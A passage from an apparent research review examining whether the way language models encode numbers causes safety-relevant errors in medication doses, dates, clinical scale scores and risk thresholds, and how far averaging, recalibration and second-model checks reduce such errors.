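Writing a number in one step could be a disadvantage when the quantity is uncertain. Suppose the next number is equally likely to be 11, 13 or 14. A model that writes digits can give each number a probability of one third. BitTokens' number head instead gives a separate probability for each bit. All three numbers have the same exponent, and their significands begin with 011, 101 and 110, so each of these bits has a two-thirds chance of being 1. The head would round each bit up to 1 and write 15, which can't be the answer. A number head that minimizes squared error would also give an impossible answer, the average of about 12.7. The calculation tests didn't expose this weakness because every problem had one right answer.

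## Do number encodings endanger safety-relevant judgments?

The argument that number encodings are a safety problem has four premises:

1. The way a model encodes numbers causes systematic errors.
2. These errors survive in deployed systems.
3. They affect judgments in which a small numerical difference changes a decision.
4. Averaging, recalibration or a check by a second model does not remove them.

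All four have to hold for the same error, and the argument is weak on this point. The errors most clearly linked to tokenization occur in long calculations, while many numbers used in safety decisions, such as a risk of 5% or a score of 4, have only one or two digits.

### Does the encoding cause systematic errors?

Number encoding affects errors in arithmetic, as the controlled training experiments and the three-digit cycle in GPT-5's accuracy showed. Forecasting systems that use binning also lose precision by design.

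For judgments, the evidence points elsewhere. Neither models' favorite numbers nor the heaping in their stated confidence clearly follows the tokenizer.

### Do the errors survive in deployed systems?

Ni points out that several methods that help models trained from scratch, such as special embeddings for digit positions, often can't be applied to existing models. A developer who finds a problem with digit grouping in an existing model therefore usually has to work around it.

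Current models still make occasional decimal errors. Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, tested 12 models without tools on calculations from radiation therapy and medical imaging. Of the 2,100 answers from the four best models, three (one in 700) contained a decimal slip that made a radiation dose ten times too large or too small.

Nusrat did not test what caused the slips. Judging from the reported errors, Claude Opus 5.5 made two and GPT-6.1 Sol made one, while Gemini 4 Argon made none in 600 answers. Three slips are too few to tell whether tokenization explains this difference, although earlier Claude and GPT models use three-digit tokens and earlier Gemini models appear to use single digits. If Gemini made such slips at the same rate as the other three models, it would still have had about a 30% chance of making none.

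Many deployed systems can also run code to do the arithmetic, the step where digit grouping does the most harm. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen2.5 models on 1,100 clinical calculations, with the formulas and correct inputs provided. Writing a program instead of calculating directly raised the larger model's accuracy from 83.5% to 90.5%. The smaller model's gain, from 72.0% to 75.3%, was within the margin of error.

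The programs still contained invented unit conversions, and some used the row next to the correct one in a scoring table. When the models had to recall the formula and find the inputs themselves, accuracy with code fell to 44.7% and 28.0%. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) likewise traces remaining errors to input extraction, unit conventions, rounding rules and date boundaries. Most of the errors that remain in systems with tools have no clear connection to how the model encodes digits.

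### Medication doses and units

Dose calculations are usually short, but a misplaced decimal point can be fatal. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby and colleagues, 2025) includes a question in which a child weighing 10 kg needs 10 mg of a painkiller per kilogram, and the bottle contains 1.25 g per 5 ml. The child needs 100 mg, and each milliliter contains 250 mg, so the right amount is 0.4 ml. Someone who converts 1.25 g to 125 mg instead of 1,250 mg will give 4 ml, ten times too much.

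On nine such questions, GPT-4o and a Claude model got everything right, 101 nurses averaged 93%, and Llama 3 8B got six right. GPT-4o and Llama 3 group digits in the same way, so grouping alone can't explain the difference in their scores. Nine questions are also too few to estimate how often a model would make a rare but dangerous error.

Unit errors can exceed a factor of ten. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) gives the example of a model that puts a creatinine level of 134 µmol/L into a formula that expects mg/dL. The correct input is about 1.5, so the model's input is 88 times too high. The model copied the number correctly but used the wrong unit, which could happen with any tokenizer.

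Some dosing errors vary between runs of the same prompt, so the way the tokenizer splits the prompt can't account for the variation. The case series *User Beware* repeated identical prompts asking six AI systems to recommend doses for patients with kidney impairment. The recommended daily dose varied by an average of 50% for OpenEvidence and 469% for ChatGPT, with the other systems in between.

Prompt wording can also matter a great deal. *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care* describes an assistant that recommends doses of a drug used to prevent organ rejection. After its developers refined the prompt, what the study calls sentinel errors fell from 13.9% of cases to 1.0%, while wrong final doses fell less, from 20.8% to 14.9%. The study did not examine tokenization.

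The most consistent dose error in Nusrat's tests was conceptual. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out a distance correction in 19 of 20 calculations of treatment beam settings. The omission would have resulted in 3.0–6.5% too much radiation. In five of those calculations, the model stated that no correction was needed.

### Dates split across tokens

Encoding can cause more problems with dates. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits 10271606, for October 27, 1606, into 102|716|06, so no token matches the month, the day or the year. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) measured how far different tokenizers departed from splitting dates into month, day and year, and compared this with models' accuracy on questions about dates.

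Accuracy was lower on more fragmented dates, by up to 10 percentage points on unusual dates. The correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was −0.61 across six models and four historical periods, and −0.42 across six models and six date formats. But the models differed in size and training as well as in their tokenizers.

Unfamiliar dates may also be harder for reasons unrelated to fragmentation. Llama 3's tokenizer fragments dates about equally in every period, with fragmentation scores of 0.27 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet Llama 3.1 8B, like GPT-4o mini, was more accurate on dates from 2010 to 2025 than on older or future ones.

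Larger models seem to reassemble dates in earlier layers. Bhatia and colleagues used dates up to 2010 to train probes to recognize when two differently written dates were the same. The probes first passed 80% accuracy at layer 4 of a 7-billion-parameter model and at layer 12 of a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), suggests that the problem depends on the language. On date arithmetic, the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. In a regression across the study's three tasks, fragmentation had almost no effect for English, German and Chinese.

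This study did not isolate tokenization either. Its measure also rises when a tokenizer splits the name of a month, as in the Hausa O|kt|oba. Models have also seen much less Hausa than English. A wrong date could disrupt a treatment schedule or a legal deadline, but neither study examined whether the errors affected decisions.

### Scores on a clinical scale

In the Clock Drawing Test, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (unrecognizable) to 5 (accurate). Low scores can indicate cognitive impairment. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had language models score 597 drawings and found that the models avoided both ends of the scale. GPT-5 rated 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0 as a 1, and 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5 as a 4.

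Neither shift changes the screening result, because the study counts a score of 3 or below as impaired. A drawing that moves from 0 to 1 still triggers a referral, and one that moves from 5 to 4 still doesn't. The models' screening errors came from larger shifts or from scores near the cutoff. The table compares the models with the best image model that the researchers trained for this task.

| Model | Impaired drawings flagged | Unimpaired drawings wrongly flagged |
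|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 55% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 72% |
| Specialized image model | 91% | 15% |

Avoiding the top score would matter a great deal with a different cutoff. GPT-5 gave 18 of the 100 perfect drawings a score of 3 or below, but a cutoff of 4 would flag 78 of the 100.

Zhang and colleagues did not vary the tokenizer, but it is an unlikely cause of GPT-5's scoring errors. Every score from 0 to 5 is a single digit, and GPT-5 could produce a 5, since it gave that score to 26 drawings that deserved a 4. Its accuracy on perfect drawings also changed with the prompt, even though the tokens for the scores stayed the same. Adding 30 scored examples raised it from 22% to 52%, while removing the clinical language lowered it to 5%.

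### An alarm set at 5%

Suppose a system sounds an alarm when a model reports an accident risk of at least 5%. The model's internal estimates for 1,000 cases are accurate and spread evenly from 3% to 7%, but it reports 5% for all of them. Every case sets off the alarm, although half of the estimates are below 5%. If an engineer raises the threshold to 5.1%, no case sets it off.

| Threshold | Alarms with exact estimates | Alarms when every report is 5% |
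|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 525 | 1,000 |
| 5.0% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 5.1% | 475 | 0 |
| 6.0% | 250 | 0 |

Moving the threshold from 5% to 5.1% affects 25 cases when the reported estimates are exact, but all 1,000 when they are rounded. With rounded estimates, changing the rule from "at least 5%" to "more than 5%" also affects all 1,000.

Although the switch is sudden, the expected cost of each wrong decision is limited because the cases are close to the threshold, where inspecting and not inspecting have similar expected costs. Suppose an accident costs $100,000 and a $5,000 inspection would prevent it, so inspecting is worthwhile when the risk is above 5%. Inspecting every case wastes an average of $1,000 on each of the 500 cases below 5%. Inspecting none loses an average of $1,000 on each of the 500 above it. Either policy costs $500,000 more than decisions based on the exact estimates, or $500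 per case, and no single mistake costs more than $2,000 in expectation.

Reporting a default number is more dangerous than rounding because it can hide cases far from the threshold. If the model also reports 5% when its internal estimate is 30%, skipping the inspection has an expected cost of $25,000.

A tokenizer doesn't force either mistake, but a system that put every risk from 3% to 7% in one bin would force the first. The third premise is therefore plausible for coarse reports in general, but the example supports a conclusion about encodings only when the encoding makes the reports coarse.

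### What averaging removes

Suppose k models each report a probability with an independent error of variance σ², plus an error b that they all share. The expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ²/k

Adding more models shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. If the estimates are spread evenly, rounding to the nearest 5% gives σ² = 25/12 squared percentage points. The table compares rounding alone with rounding plus a shared default that makes every report 10 points too high.

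| Models | Typical error, rounding only | Typical error, rounding and shared default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points | 10.1 points |
| 9 | 0.5 points | 10.0 points |
| 100 | 0.1 points | 10.0 points |

Rounding errors are independent only if the unrounded estimates differ enough. If nine models all estimate 72%, they all write 70%, and their average is also 70%. If their estimates vary so that 60% of the models write 70% and 40% write 75%, the average is the correct 72%.

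Models' errors usually fall between independent and identical. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models that judged how one statement relates to another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more such models could raise this to only about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, but on two other datasets the best member beat the panel.

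Other studies find similar overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

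*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models' probability forecasts on 568 questions. That figure exaggerates how much the models resemble each other, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome, coded 0 or 1. Suppose two forecasters choose their answers at random, independently of each other and of the outcomes, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half the events happen, their errors will still have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86.

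The direction of the errors is better evidence that the models share a bias. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 11.8, 7.1 and 14.0 points on average. Averaging their forecasts leaves a bias of 11.0 points, which is larger than the least biased model's 7.1.

These results support the fourth premise for shared errors, but they don't connect those errors to number encodings. Kohli's panel included models with three-digit tokens and models with single-digit tokens, and its tasks were mainly about language. Errors that come from tokenization may be easier to catch by comparing models. If one model misaligns a sum by three places and another by one, they will usually give different wrong answers.

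### What recalibration can recover

Recalibration replaces each probability a model reports with the frequency at which events given that probability actually happened. If events to which a model assigns a 95% probability happen 85% of the time, the system changes 95% to 85%. This can remove a shared bias that averaging leaves behind, if there are enough known outcomes and the model keeps behaving the same way.

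Recalibration can't separate cases that received the same report. Suppose half of the events reported as 95% have a true probability of 95% and the other half have a true probability of 75%. Recalibration correctly changes the report to the average, 85%, but each case is still off by 10 points. The remaining error adds the variance of the true probabilities within the group to the expected Brier score, here 0.1² = 0.01. For the alarm, where the estimates are spread evenly from 3% to 7%, it adds only 0.04²/12 ≈ 0.00013.

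Recalibration doesn't make the alarm less sensitive to its threshold either. Those estimates already average 5%, so the reports stay at 5%. If the observed frequency were 5.2%, recalibration would move all 1,000 cases above a 5.1% threshold together. It would take about 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.001² = 47,500 known outcomes for the difference between 5.2% and 5% to be twice its standard error.

The same limit applies to the clock drawings. Zhang and colleagues recommend calibrating the models' scores but did not test this. A correction could raise every 4 that GPT-5 gives, but it couldn't separate the drawings that deserved a 5 from the rest. That would require more information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to the other scores, or a second look at the drawings.

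### Checking with a second model

A second model can be a good check on numerical errors. Nusrat also gave the 12 models calculations by an imaginary colleague, half of which contained a planted error. Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors and wrongly flagged no more than 4% of the correct calculations. Most of the errors were large (85% changed the result by at least 5%), so these figures are weak evidence of how well the models catch subtle mistakes.

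False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose one calculation in 100 is wrong, and a checker catches 99% of errors but flags 4% of correct results. It will raise about five alarms per 100 calculations, and only one will be real.

A checker that shares a misconception with the model it checks can approve wrong results and reject correct ones. In a follow-up test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the distance correction in all 20 of its own calculations. When it saw only a colleague's result, it accepted all 20 results that lacked the correction and rejected 19 of the 20 correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 made the correction every time in its own work but still accepted 6 of the 20 wrong results.

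Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims, 1% of false claims will get past both models when their errors are independent, but 4.2% will when their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each model's error rate reduces it to 2.0%.

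Gorbett and colleagues found those two correlations, which averaged 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, when they trained probes to judge claims from the activations of 15 open-weight models. Yet choosing models from different families reduced the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe, and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A more accurate checker may therefore help more than one from a different company.

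### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how changing only the tokenizer affects a risk estimate, a dose or a clinical score. The closest experiments, which train otherwise identical models with different tokenizers, measure arithmetic or general benchmark performance. The correlations between models' errors come mostly from questions about language and general knowledge, so they don't show whether models with different tokenizers share fewer numerical errors.

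A direct test could start from models like Meister's, which differ only in their tokenizers. Researchers would fine-tune them on risk questions whose correct probabilities follow from the facts provided. They could then compare the models' errors, how much their estimates cluster on round numbers, and the share of estimates that fall on the wrong side of a fixed threshold. Training several models with each tokenizer from different random starts would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

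Those models are small, so the results might not carry over to much larger ones. An easier test on a deployed model would be to move the token boundaries in the input, for example by writing a dose as 12,500 mg instead of 12500 mg, and measure how often the recommendation changes. Each version would need repeated runs, because recommendations can vary widely even for the same prompt. The test would also need other separators as controls, as in Singh and Strouse's tests.
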